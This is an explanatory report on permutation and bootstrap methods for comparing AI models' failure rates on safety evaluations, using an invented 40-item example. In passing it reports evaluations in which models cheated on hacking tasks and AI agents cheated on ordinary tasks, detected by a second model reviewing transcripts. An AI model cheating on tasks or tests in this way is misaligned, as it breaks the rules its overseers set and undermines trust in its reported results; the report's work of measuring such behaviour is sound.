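# Permutation and resampling methods for comparing AI models on safety evaluations

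## What does it mean to say that one model is safer than another on a test?

Permutation tests and bootstrap methods gauge the uncertainty of a result by reshuffling or redrawing the data. More familiar methods use a formula, which usually assumes a large sample of unrelated observations. Developers, government institutes and testing firms run different AI models through the same safety evaluation and publish how often each one misbehaved. The choice of method matters because these evaluations often contain only a few dozen test items, many of them variations on one another, and the models fail few of them. When one model comes out ahead, a reader needs to know whether another few dozen items of the same kind could easily have reversed the order.

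### From answers to a failure rate

An item is one prompt, task or question, and a run is one answer or attempt by a model on that item. A grader (a person, a fixed rule or another AI model) marks each run as safe or unsafe. With one run per item, the results form a table with a row for each item and a column for each model. Each cell is 1 if the run was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, so the average of a column is that model's failure rate.

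*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports one cheating rate per model. The models were given hacking tasks in which they had to find a hidden string of characters while keeping to stated rules. A second AI model then read the full record of each run and labelled any attempt to cheat. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), according to the technology news site The Decoder, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

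Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely on pass/fail proportions as their main or only measure, typically with no confidence interval. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between degrees of harm. On most tests, then, a "safer" model is one that failed less often, and a mildly rude reply may count as much as help with a weapon.

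Even in that narrow sense, a measured failure rate is an estimate, because the test could have included different items and the model could have answered the same items differently. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing evaluations, reports that when a model samples its answers at random, its results can differ between two runs of the same evaluation by more than the published gap between two different models.

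### A running example

This report applies every method to the same invented data set. Two models, A and B, each answer the same 40 prompts once. The prompts cover 8 scenarios, such as an agent coming across a colleague's password, with 5 variants of each.

| | B fails | B is safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| A is safe | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 5 | 35 | 40 |

Model A fails 12 of 40 prompts (30%) and Model B fails 5 (12.5%), a difference of 17.5 percentage points. All of the difference comes from the 11 discordant items, the prompts that only one model fails. Model A fails 9 of these and Model B fails 2. The discordant items are spread unevenly over the scenarios.

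| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-only minus B-only failures | +4 | +3 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

### Items as draws from a larger population

To judge how far 17.5 points might be from the true value, we first have to define the true value. Much later work on AI evaluations starts from the definition that Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, gave in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). He treats the items in a test as random draws from an infinite, unseen population of possible items. A model's true score is its average over that whole population, and its average over the 40 items at hand is an estimate of that score.

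Miller splits the score on item *i* into two parts:

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average score the model would get on that item over endless runs, and ε_i is the luck of the particular run. The variance of the test average, which measures its spread over imagined repetitions of the whole test, is then

(Var(x) + E[σ_i²]) / n

where n is the number of items, Var(x) is the variation between items and E[σ_i²] is the average variation between runs on the same item. More runs per item shrink only the second term. More items shrink both.

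The standard error is the square root of this variance. It gives the typical distance between the estimate and the population value. For pass/fail scores with an observed failure rate p, it can be estimated as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

which comes to 7.2 points for model A and 5.2 points for model B.

The central limit theorem lets us turn a standard error into a statement about probability. If scores are drawn independently from one population with finite variance, the distribution of their average approaches a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on the population mean as the number of draws grows. This holds whatever the distribution of the single scores, so it applies even though each score here can only be 0 or 1. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate,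 should capture the true value about 95% of the time.

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the share of intervals that should contain the true value if the sampling were repeated many times. Readers often mistake it for the chance that one particular interval, already computed, contains the true value. Statisticians call the share of intervals that actually contain the true value the method's coverage. If a method is meant to produce 95% intervals but its coverage is 88%, its error bars are too short.

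The central limit theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't specify how many draws are enough. The analyst also adds a second approximation by estimating the spread from the same data. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats the normal curve as usable above 100 items, while *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against using it below a few hundred. The running example has 40 items, which is below both thresholds.

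### The standard error of a difference

With two models there are two ways to proceed. The unpaired analysis treats the two failure rates as if they came from separate tests and combines their standard errors:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For the example, this gives a standard error of √(0.00525 + 0.00273) = 0.089, or 8.9 points. The 95% interval around the 17.5-point difference then runs from almost exactly 0 to 35 points. An outsider needs only the two published rates and the numbers of items to calculate this interval, even if the two developers used different items.

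Because both models faced the same prompts, a paired comparison starts with the difference on each item, which is +1 where only A fails, −1 where only B fails, and 0 where the models agree. The example has nine values of +1, two of −1 and 29 zeros, with a mean of 0.175. The squared deviations from this mean sum to 9.775. Dividing by 39 (one less than the number of items, the usual correction for having estimated the mean) gives a variance of 0.251, and the standard error is √(0.251/40) = 0.079, or 7.9 points. The 95% interval now runs from about 2 to 33 points.

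Some items are hard for both models, and pairing helps because this shared difficulty cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. Miller shows that the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance of the two models' item averages, divided by n. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which summarizes Miller's paper for a wider audience, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' item scores on popular evaluations. The correlation in the example is about 0.25, just below that range, so pairing reduces the variance by only a little over a fifth.

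That gain is still enough to change the result of a significance test. The test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the two models have the same failure rate in the population. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the observed one in either direction. To calculate it, the analyst divides the difference by its standard error and looks up the resulting z-score on the normal curve. If the null hypothesis holds, a z-score falls beyond 1 in either direction 32% of the time, beyond 1.96 5% of the time, and beyond 5 less than once in a million. The unpaired z-score is 1.96, with a p-value of 0.050, which is right at the conventional threshold of 0.05. The paired z-score is 2.21, with a p-value of 0.027, which is below the threshold. As Bowyer and colleagues point out, rejecting the null hypothesis at the 5% level is equivalent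 to finding that the 95% interval excludes zero, so a flaw in the interval is also a flaw in the test.

A p-value of 0.027 means that if the models were equally safe, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur about 2.7% of the time. It is not the probability that the models are equally safe.

### False alarms and missed differences

The false positive rate is how often a comparison finds a difference when there is none. An analyst who declares a difference whenever p is below 0.05 has a false positive rate of 5% if the p-values are accurate. The main question in choosing between the standard formula and its alternatives is whether their p-values are accurate on small safety tests.

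Power is how often a test detects a real difference of a given size. Miller derives a formula that links power to the number of items. In Miller's example, scores vary smoothly between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5 between the two models. Detecting a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time, at a 5% false positive rate, then takes about 969 independent items. With 40 items and the spread in the running example, the smallest gap the test would detect 80% of the time is about 22 points by the same formula, which is larger than the observed gap. If the true difference were exactly 17.5 points, the paired test would detect it only about 60% of the time. So finding "no significant difference" on a test of this size is weak evidence that two models are equally safe.

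### This list of items, or all items like them

An evaluator does not have to adopt Miller's population. They may care only about the 40 prompts on the list, perhaps because these are known problems that a new version was supposed to fix. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two aims in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They call performance on the fixed set of items "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar items "generalized accuracy".

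Comparing models on a fixed list of prompts and comparing them on the wider population of prompts require different error bars. Suppose models A and B each gave the same answer every time they saw the same prompt. On the fixed list, A would then fail exactly seven more prompts than B, with no uncertainty, and the interval of 2 to 33 points would not apply. If the answers vary from run to run, some uncertainty remains even for the fixed list, but one run per item is not enough to separate it from the variation between items. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of the publication, states that the usual standard error gives intervals that are too wide for the fixed list but valid for the wider population. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population.

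Most claims that one model is safer than another are about a larger population of prompts, since nobody deploys a model to answer 40 known prompts. But safety prompts aren't drawn at random from a population. Researchers write them, often to provoke failures, so the population is just the other prompts those researchers might have written. Anthropic offers a workable interpretation, which is that the original conclusion should generally hold on a new test whose items have the same spread of difficulty. On that reading, "B is safer than A on this test" is a prediction about a second test made in the same way. We can infer much less from it about the requests that real users send.

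### Where safety tests strain the formula

Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary when a test has many questions and no complicated sampling scheme. Safety tests often have few questions and a complicated sampling scheme. Specialised test items need expert authors and careful labels, and Bowyer and colleagues note that benchmarks built this way often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task. The items also tend to come in clusters of related items, such as variants of one scenario. Results within a cluster are correlated, so they provide less information than results from the same number of unrelated items.

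Many evaluators also run each item several times, which adds rows to the table but no new items. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) includes a test with three answers per prompt, in which most prompts produced no failure from any model. When failures are that rare, the formula has to estimate the standard error from very few of them. For a model that never fails, both p and the estimated standard error are zero.

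One current benchmark, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, has all of these features. It is a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, and it gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios share 11 environments and that the company ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 0.8% and 1.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. The 0.3-point gap between the two OpenAI models could come from a handful of runs in one scenario.

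The running example has a milder version of the same problem. Seven of model A's nine solo failures fall in two of the eight scenarios, but the interval of 2 to 33 points is calculated as if those failures were independent.

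## How does a permutation test compare two models, and what does it assume?

A permutation test uses reshuffled versions of the data instead of the normal curve. If models A and B were equally safe, it would be random which of them failed a discordant item. The test therefore swaps the two labels in every possible way, or in many random ways, and counts how often the gap is at least 17.5 points.

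### The sign-flip test, step by step

With paired data, swapping the labels on an item reverses the sign of its difference, hence the name sign-flip test.

1. Start with the per-item differences from the paired comparison, whose average is 0.175.
2. Keep or reverse the sign of each difference, and average again.
3. Repeat this for every possible pattern of signs.
4. Count the patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one, including the original pattern. Their share of all patterns is the p-value.

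Flipping the sign of a zero difference changes nothing, so only the 11 discordant items affect the result. They have 2^11 = 2,048 sign patterns, compared with more than a trillion (2^40) for all 40 items.

| Split of the 11 discordant items | 6–5 | 7–4 | 8–3 | 9–2 | 10–1 | 11–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the models (points) | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| Sign patterns, in either direction | 924 | 660 | 330 | 110 | 22 | 2 |

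A gap of 17.5 points or more appears in 110 + 22 + 2 = 134 patterns, so p = 134/2,048 = 0.065. The paired z-test gave p = 0.027 for the same data.

R. A. Fisher introduced the test in 1935, using Charles Darwin's measurements of maize plants. Darwin had compared the height of each cross-fertilized plant with that of a self-fertilized plant paired with it. *Multiple testing* (2026) repeats the calculation for six of the pairs and finds that 44 of the 64 sign patterns give a total at least as far from zero as the observed total. Darwin's full set of 15 pairs has 32,768 patterns, and Fisher carried out that test without a computer. E. J. G. Pitman developed the theory further in 1937 and 1938.

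### Drawing patterns at random

When there are too many patterns to list, software draws a random sample of them. *evalci* lists every pattern for up to 12 items, while *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI models editing code, lists them for up to 20 tasks and draws 100,000 at random for 36 tasks.

If *b* of *B* random patterns are at least as extreme as the data, the p-value is

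p = (b + 1)/(B + 1)

The extra 1 counts the original data, which is itself one of the possible patterns. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that leaving it out and using b/B usually raises the false positive rate, even though b/B is an unbiased estimate of the p-value from full enumeration. By their formula, a test at the 5% level using b/B has a false positive rate of 5.9% with 100 random draws and 9.5% with 20.

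The error matters more when an analyst runs many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and those p-values would stay at zero after any correction for multiple comparisons. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how misaligned behaviour arises inside language models, uses 10,000 draws and the formula with the extra 1 for this reason.

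In the running example, 10,000 draws would usually give a p-value within 0.005 of the true 0.065. Adding a few more draws does not always help, as the title of *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) suggests. With 19 draws, p reaches 0.05 if none of them is as extreme as the data. A 20th draw would also have to be less extreme than the data, which makes the condition slightly harder to meet. Using one fewer draw than a round number, such as 999 or 9,999, avoids this problem at the 5% level.

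### Shuffling labels when the items differ

If two developers used different items, there are no per-item differences to flip. The label shuffle instead pools all the results, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the difference between the groups. The p-value is again the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as extreme as the observed one.

If we ignored the pairing in the running example, we would pool all 80 results, 17 of them failures, and could assign 40 to model A in about 10^23 ways. The two groups differ by seven or more failures in 9.9% of these assignments, so p = 0.099. The sign-flip test gives a smaller p-value because it compares the models only within items.

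On 0/1 data the label shuffle is the same as Fisher's exact test, which goes back to another of Fisher's 1935 examples, retold in *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024). A colleague claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first, so Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had the milk first, so someone guessing would get them all right with probability 1/70.

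### Why the test is exact

Results are exchangeable if swapping the labels A and B on any choice of items leaves the results' joint distribution unchanged. If this holds in the running example, then given the 11 discordant items, each of the 2,048 sign patterns was equally likely. The test rejects only when the observed pattern is among the most extreme 5%, so the false positive rate is at most 5%. This bound holds for any set of discordant items, so it also holds on average over all such sets.

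This argument doesn't assume a normal distribution or require a minimum number of items. "Exact" here means that the false positive rate never exceeds the stated level, though it can be well below it. With 11 discordant items, a 9–2 split gives p = 0.065 and a 10–1 split gives p = 0.012, and no p-value between them is possible. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects only when the split is 10–1 or 11–0, so its false positive rate is 1.2%.

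The proof also requires the list of patterns to be the same whichever pattern the analyst starts from. The full set of sign flips meets this condition, but a hand-picked subset may not. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) gives the example of "balanced" permutations, in which each new group takes equal numbers from both old ones. Researchers have used them because they look fair, but they produce too many false positives.

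The test does not strictly require independent items. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026), which applies it to the internal structure of neural networks, requires only that flipping any of the signs leave the joint distribution unchanged. In practice, items that tend to favour the same model violate this condition, because flipping the sign of only one of them creates a pattern that would rarely occur.

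### Interchangeable models and equal failure rates

Exchangeability is a stronger claim than equal failure rates. Suppose model A fails every prompt about weapons, model B fails every prompt about self-harm, and the test population contains equal numbers of each kind of prompt. The two failure rates are equal, but the models are not interchangeable because they fail on different topics.

For 0/1 results on independently drawn items, equal failure rates imply symmetric differences, which is all that the sign-flip test requires. Let q₊ be the probability that only A fails a randomly drawn item and q₋ the probability that only B does. The expected difference is q₊ − q₋. If the failure rates are equal, this is zero, so a difference of +1 is exactly as likely as −1. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which concerns AI agents that test revised versions of themselves, proves the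 one-sided result. Given the number of discordant items, the new version's wins follow a binomial distribution, with a probability of at most one half if the new version is no better than the old.

The argument depends on drawing the items at random. In a fixed list of 40 prompts, A may be reliably worse on some and B on others, so the differences on individual prompts are not symmetric around zero even if the overall rates are equal. The test then tends to be conservative, because it counts these stable differences as random variation.

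A non-significant result doesn't show that two models behave alike, even on a large test. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a clinical AI agent changes its decision when only the description of the patient's background changes. It points out that a test of direction can miss opposite effects that cancel across cases, as in the example of weapons and self-harm. A large number of discordant items doesn't show that two models differ, either. In the same study, the agent's decision differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs on identical cases. The evidence for a difference is how unevenly the discordant items split.

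### Graded scores

With graded scores, equal averages no longer guarantee that the differences are symmetric around zero. Suppose a grader rates harm from 0 to 10. On 90% of items A's answer is one point worse than B's, and on the other 10% B's answer is nine points worse than A's. The average difference is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. A test of ten items has a 35% chance of including none of the rare items. All ten differences are then +1, and the sign-flip test gives p = 2/1,024 = 0.002, so its false positive rate is about 35% instead of 5%. With 40 items the rate falls to about 9%.

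Reshuffling the results differently doesn't remove this problem. In *Limitations of randomization tests in finite samples*, Dutz and Zhang (2025) prove that there is generally no exact randomization test of the hypothesis that the average difference is zero. They note an exception for data whose only possible values are −L, 0 and L, which covers the differences between pass/fail results. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the sign-flip test is approximately valid in large samples even without symmetry, and *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) shows the same for a wider class of models. But ten items are not a large sample, and many safety tests look for rare, severe failures.

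The same concern applies to cluster totals. In the running example, a scenario total could be any whole number from −5 to +5, so an analyst who flips whole scenarios has to assume symmetry separately.

### Studentising the statistic

The label shuffle has a further weakness, which can persist in large samples. It is exact if the two models' scores have identical distributions. If only the averages are equal, the test can go wrong when the models' scores have different spreads and the models answered different numbers of items. Suppose A answers *m* items and B answers *n*, and their scores have variances σ_A² and σ_B². The true variance of the difference between their averages is

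σ_A²/m + σ_B²/n

but in the shuffled data it is approximately

σ_A²/n + σ_B²/m

because shuffling mixes the two sets of scores. Suppose A's harm scores have a standard deviation of 3 over 20 items, and B's have a standard deviation of 1 over 180 items. The true standard error is then 0.67 but the shuffled data suggest 0.32. By the normal approximation, the test would report a difference about 36% of the time when the averages are equal.

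The remedy is to studentise the statistic, which means dividing the difference by its estimated standard error and recalculating both after every shuffle. Chung and Romano proved in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) that the observed and shuffled statistics then have the same distribution in large samples. The test also remains exact when the two models' scores have identical distributions.

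Studentising doesn't change the result of a sign-flip test of a simple average. Flipping signs leaves the squared differences unchanged, so the standard error depends only on the size of the average. A larger average gives a larger studentised value, so the sign patterns stay in the same order. Studentising is also unnecessary for independent 0/1 results, because two models with equal failure rates have identical distributions.

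### McNemar's test and the 0.05 threshold

On 0/1 data the sign-flip test is a much older test under another name. Flipping the signs of 11 discordant items is like tossing 11 fair coins, so the p-value comes directly from the binomial distribution. This is the sign test, also known as the exact version of McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The more common version replaces the coin tosses with a normal curve. With 9 discordant items against 2,

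z = (9 − 2)/√(9 + 2) = 2.11

and the square of z is the chi-squared statistic. The paired z-test gave 2.21 because it measures the spread around the observed difference, whereas McNemar's formula measures it around zero, as the null hypothesis requires.

| Test | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| Paired z-test | 0.027 |
| McNemar's chi-squared | 0.035 |
| McNemar's mid-p | 0.039 |
| Exact McNemar (sign-flip) test | 0.065 |
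| McNemar's chi-squared with continuity correction | 0.070 |

The last four tests use the same 9–2 split, but their p-values fall on both sides of 0.05 because they count the observed result differently. If the models are equally safe, a split more lopsided than 9–2 has a probability of 1.2%, and a 9–2 split in either direction has a probability of 5.4%. The exact test adds the two, giving 6.5% when the sum is calculated from unrounded values. The mid-p version includes only half of the 5.4%, giving 3.9%. The chi-squared versions differ for much the same reason. Both use a normal curve to approximate a bar chart of the probabilities, and the plain formula starts counting in the middle of the bar for 9–2. The continuity correction subtracts 1 from the 7 in the formula, which moves the starting point to the edge of the bar.

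The mid-p version does not guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%. With 11 discordant items, it rejects at a 9–2 split, which gives a rate of 6.5%. The rate is often lower for other numbers of discordant items. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports that the average rate never exceeded 5% in any of the 9,595 scenarios it calculated, but this has not been proved for all cases.

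Fagerland and colleagues give a medical example in which seven children developed a lung condition after a transplant and one lost it. The p-values were 0.034 for the plain chi-squared test, 0.039 for mid-p and 0.070 for the exact test. In another of their examples, 161 patients produced only 22 discordant pairs, split 16–6, and the plain and exact tests again fell on opposite sides of 0.05. Adding items to an evaluation therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement between these tests if most of the added items turn out the same for both models.

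Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version and advise against ever reporting the exact or continuity-corrected one. *TRIAGE*, a review of evaluation methods for clinical AI, also describes mid-p as often preferred in small to moderate samples. *evalci* instead uses the exact version below 25 discordant pairs and the corrected version above. Small safety tests already have little power, so mid-p seems the better default unless a false claim would be especially harmful. An analyst should choose the version before seeing the data, because with a 9–2 split the choice determines whether the difference is significant.

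### When many results share the same wording

All of these versions fail if the differences are not independent. Helm and Priebe (2026) demonstrate this with simulated market surveys in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*. They instructed language models to play shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes. Each shopper, or persona, read several paraphrases of a message about buying a product and answered yes or no when asked if they would be interested in buying it too.

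Helm and Priebe measured false positives by dividing 50 paraphrases of a wish to buy sneakers into two halves and treating them as two different messages. Both halves describe the same product, so any preference detected is a false positive. They applied two standard tests to the differences between personas. The sign test counts how many personas lean each way, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also accounts for how strongly they lean. Both tests produced false positives far more than 5% of the time, and in some designs more than 80% of the time.

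This happened because every persona read the same paraphrases. If one half happened to contain a more appealing phrase, most personas leaned towards that half. The tests treated the 50 personas as independent evidence, even though the result depended largely on a few wordings.

Helm and Priebe's permutation test first averages over the personas, which leaves one difference per pair of paraphrases, and then flips the signs of those differences. Anything that the personas share through the wording now flips as a whole. With 50 personas, five paraphrases per side and five answers to each, the sign test had false positive rates of 35% to 71% across nine models. The permutation test had rates of 2% to 7%. (A tenth model answered yes to everything.)

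The experiment is more convincing than the accompanying theory. Helm and Priebe's formal model adds the same wording effect to both messages, so the effect cancels out of the difference between them. But the false positives arise because the two messages are worded differently, as they were in the sneaker experiment.

The results for small designs are also puzzling. Five pairs of paraphrases have only 32 sign patterns, so with full enumeration the two-sided p-value cannot be below 2/32 = 0.0625. Yet the paper reports that the test detected a difference between sneakers and boots up to 67% of the time with five paraphrases per side. The published algorithm could reach that figure only through chance error from using very few random flips, so the reported results probably come from a somewhat different procedure. This discrepancy does not affect the explanation of why the standard tests fail.

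The p-value of 0.065 in the running example has the same weakness, because it treats the five variants of each scenario as independent.

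## How does the bootstrap put an interval around a difference between models?

The sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.065 for the running example, but it doesn't indicate how large the gap between models A and B might be. The bootstrap estimates a range for the gap by treating the 40 observed items as a stand-in for the whole population, drawing new 40-item tests from them, and recording how much the gap varies across these tests.

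### The paired bootstrap, step by step

1. Draw 40 item numbers at random, with replacement. Some items come up two or three times, and on average 14 or 15 of the 40 do not come up at all.
2. Take both models' results on the drawn items. An item that came up twice counts twice for both models.
3. Calculate the difference between the two failure rates on this resample.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the differences.
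5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The ends of what remains are the 95% percentile interval.

In the running example, the interval is 2.5 to 32.5 points. Model A does at least as well as model B in about 1.7% of resamples. That is less than 2.5%, so the interval excludes zero.

Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, suggested in 1993 that 1,000 resamples were enough for an interval. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) recommends 10,000 for routine use, because computers have become much faster. Extra resamples only reduce the noise from random drawing. The resampled differences centre on the observed 17.5 points, so adding more does not bring the estimate closer to the true gap.

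### Both models need the same draws

If we drew items separately for each model, a resample might give model A many of the hard prompts and model B many of the easy ones, and part of the gap would come from the prompts. In the running example, drawing separately raises the variance of the gap from 0.0061 to 0.0080. The percentile interval widens and now runs from 0 to 35 points. This is the unpaired interval again, and it no longer excludes zero.

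Hesterberg's general rule is to resample data the way they were collected. This means drawing each model's results separately if the models answered different items, and drawing both results for an item together if they answered the same ones. The job-search company Indeed drew results together in a July 2026 guide to bootstrapping evaluations, which compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning on 1,351 maths questions. For the model Qwen 3 8B, this let it put an interval of 0.4 to 1.6 points around a gap of only 1.0 point.

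### Why the result is so close to the standard interval

The standard formula gave an interval of 2.0 to 33.0 points, almost the same as the bootstrap interval. Each resampled gap is an average of 40 independent draws, so by the central limit theorem the resampled gaps are nearly normally distributed. Their standard deviation is 7.8 points, close to the formula's standard error of 7.9, so the middle 95% of them extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap. Most of the remaining difference between the two intervals is rounding, because the gap on 40 items can only change in steps of 2.5 points.

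So for a simple average, the percentile bootstrap is a roundabout way of calculating nearly the same interval as the formula. Both assume that the items are independent.

### Why the basic version is too narrow on small tests

The first cause is that the bootstrap omits the n − 1 correction. The standard variance formula divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1, but the resamples come from a population whose variance is that sum divided by n. The bootstrap therefore underestimates the variance by a factor of (n − 1)/n, and the standard error by the square root of that factor.

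The percentile interval also makes no allowance for having estimated the spread from the data. On normally distributed scores, the usual remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger number from Student's t distribution, which has wider tails. For 40 items that number is 2.02, and for 10 items it is 2.26. Hesterberg calculates the combined effect for normal data:

| Items | Standard error, as a share of the correct one | 1.96 as a share of the t value | Chance of missing the true value on each side (target 2.5%) |
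|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 3.6% |
| 40 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 3.0% |
| 80 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 2.8% |

At 40 items these two effects are modest. They become severe when an analyst resamples within small groups, because they then depend on the size of each group, not the total. In one case from Hesterberg, a British government welfare survey had two people in each group, so the bootstrap standard error was about 30% too small.

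The bootstrap can only draw outcomes that have already occurred, which causes a problem with pass/fail data that the table leaves out. Suppose model A alone had failed 4 of the 40 items and model B alone had failed none. No resample could favour model A, and only 1.5% would miss all four items and show no gap. The percentile interval would run from 2.5 to 20 points and exclude zero, although the sign-flip test gives p = 2/16 = 0.125 for the same data. If B alone failed 5% of items in the population, a sample of 40 would still contain no such item 13% of the time, and the bootstrap does not account for this possibility.

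With 0/1 data, the difference between models can take only certain values, so the interval can be too long or too short. In the running example, it contains 96.3% of the resamples instead of 95%, because there is no possible cut-off in between.

Hesterberg remarks that people use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, and that this is backward. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, strongly advises against bootstrap intervals on tests of fewer than 100 items.

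### Repairs for the width

The simplest fix is to discard fewer resamples from each end. With 40 items, Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval discards 2.03% from each end instead of 2.5%, which makes up for both effects in the table. In the running example, the lower end doesn't move because the 1.7% of resamples at or below zero are still discarded. Another method, the bootknife, leaves out one random item before each resample and then draws 40 with replacement from the other 39. For an average, this adds exactly the missing variance.

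The smooth bootstrap adds a small, normally distributed random amount to every value it draws. If that amount has a standard deviation of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the data, it restores the missing variance and removes the steps. But it produces impossible results, such as an item on which model A has 0.93 more failures than model B. Hesterberg lists discrete data among the cases where smoothing can't be used.

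### Repairs for skewed data

On a harm scale from 0 to 10, most answers might score near 0 and a few might score 9. A sample with too few of the severe answers has too low an average and too small a spread. A good interval therefore has to extend further above the sample average than below it. The percentile interval does this, but Hesterberg shows that in large samples it makes only about a third of the necessary adjustment.

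The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval changes which percentiles to read off. In place of the 2.5th percentile it uses

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)))

where Φ converts a z-score into a probability and z is −1.96. The upper end uses z = +1.96. The bias term z₀ depends on the share of resamples below the observed value, and is zero if that share is one half. The acceleration *a* measures skewness. If both are zero, the formula returns the ordinary percentiles.

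On 0/1 data, ties can distort the bias term, z₀. In the running example, about one resample in eight has a gap of exactly 17.5 points, the observed value. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) defines z₀ by counting only the resamples strictly below the observed value. That share is 44%, which gives a z₀ of −0.15 and a BCa interval of 0 to 30 points. If we also count half of the ties as below, z₀ is almost zero and the interval returns to 2.5 to 32.5 points, so whether it excludes zero depends on how the software treats ties.

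The studentised bootstrap, or bootstrap t, calculates a standard error for each resample as well as a gap. For every resample it forms

t* = (resampled gap − observed gap)/resampled standard error

and uses the percentiles of t* in place of ±1.96. The upper percentile sets the lower end of the interval, and the lower percentile sets the upper end. The data thus supply their own version of the t table, including any skewness. For strongly skewed data this is the most accurate of the intervals that Hesterberg compares.

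Its weakness is that it can divide by zero. If a resample contains no discordant items, every difference in it is zero, and so is its standard error. With three discordant items out of 40, all favouring the same model, this happens in 4.4% of resamples, which is enough to make one end of the interval infinite. Owen observed infinite intervals in count data with as many as 19 observations.

### Repairs for missing items and unseen outcomes

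The Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin proposed in 1981, gives every item a random positive weight instead of drawing some items and omitting others. Because no item drops out, the standard error is zero only when all the differences are equal. The intervals are still too narrow, since for an average the variance is slightly smaller than that of the ordinary bootstrap. Owen combines the Bayesian and studentised bootstraps, using weights that are often close to zero but never reach it.

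None of these methods can produce an outcome absent from the data. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, proposes adding a few invented observations before resampling, one or two for each possible outcome. If we add one item to each of the four cells of the running example's first table, the interval becomes 0 to 32 points, but the estimate shrinks from 17.5 to 15.9 points.

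Owen found that BCa intervals tend to be short and to miss the true value too often, while studentised intervals miss it less often but can be very long. There is no agreed rule for how much extra width to accept for one more percentage point of coverage, so choosing a variant takes judgement. For a safety comparison, an interval that is too wide seems the better error, because one that is too short may lead a developer to treat an uncertain difference as settled.

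### A bootstrap test is a different calculation

A bootstrap interval describes variation around the observed gap, but a test requires an estimate of how the gap would vary if the models were equally safe. We can get one by subtracting the observed average, 0.175, from every difference, so that the values +1, 0 and −1 become 0.825, −0.175 and −1.175. We then resample these centred values and count how often the resampled average is at least 0.175 away from zero. *evalci* offers this as its "null-shifted" bootstrap test.

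For the running example, the centred version gives p = 0.037, compared with 0.065 from the sign-flip test. Like the paired z-test, it measures the spread around the observed gap, which is smaller than the spread around zero. Its possible totals are also closer together, so less of the probability falls exactly on the observed value.

Hesterberg advises against centring because it is inaccurate for skewed data and can produce impossible values, as it does here. A better method keeps the original values and draws them with unequal probabilities, chosen to make the average gap zero.

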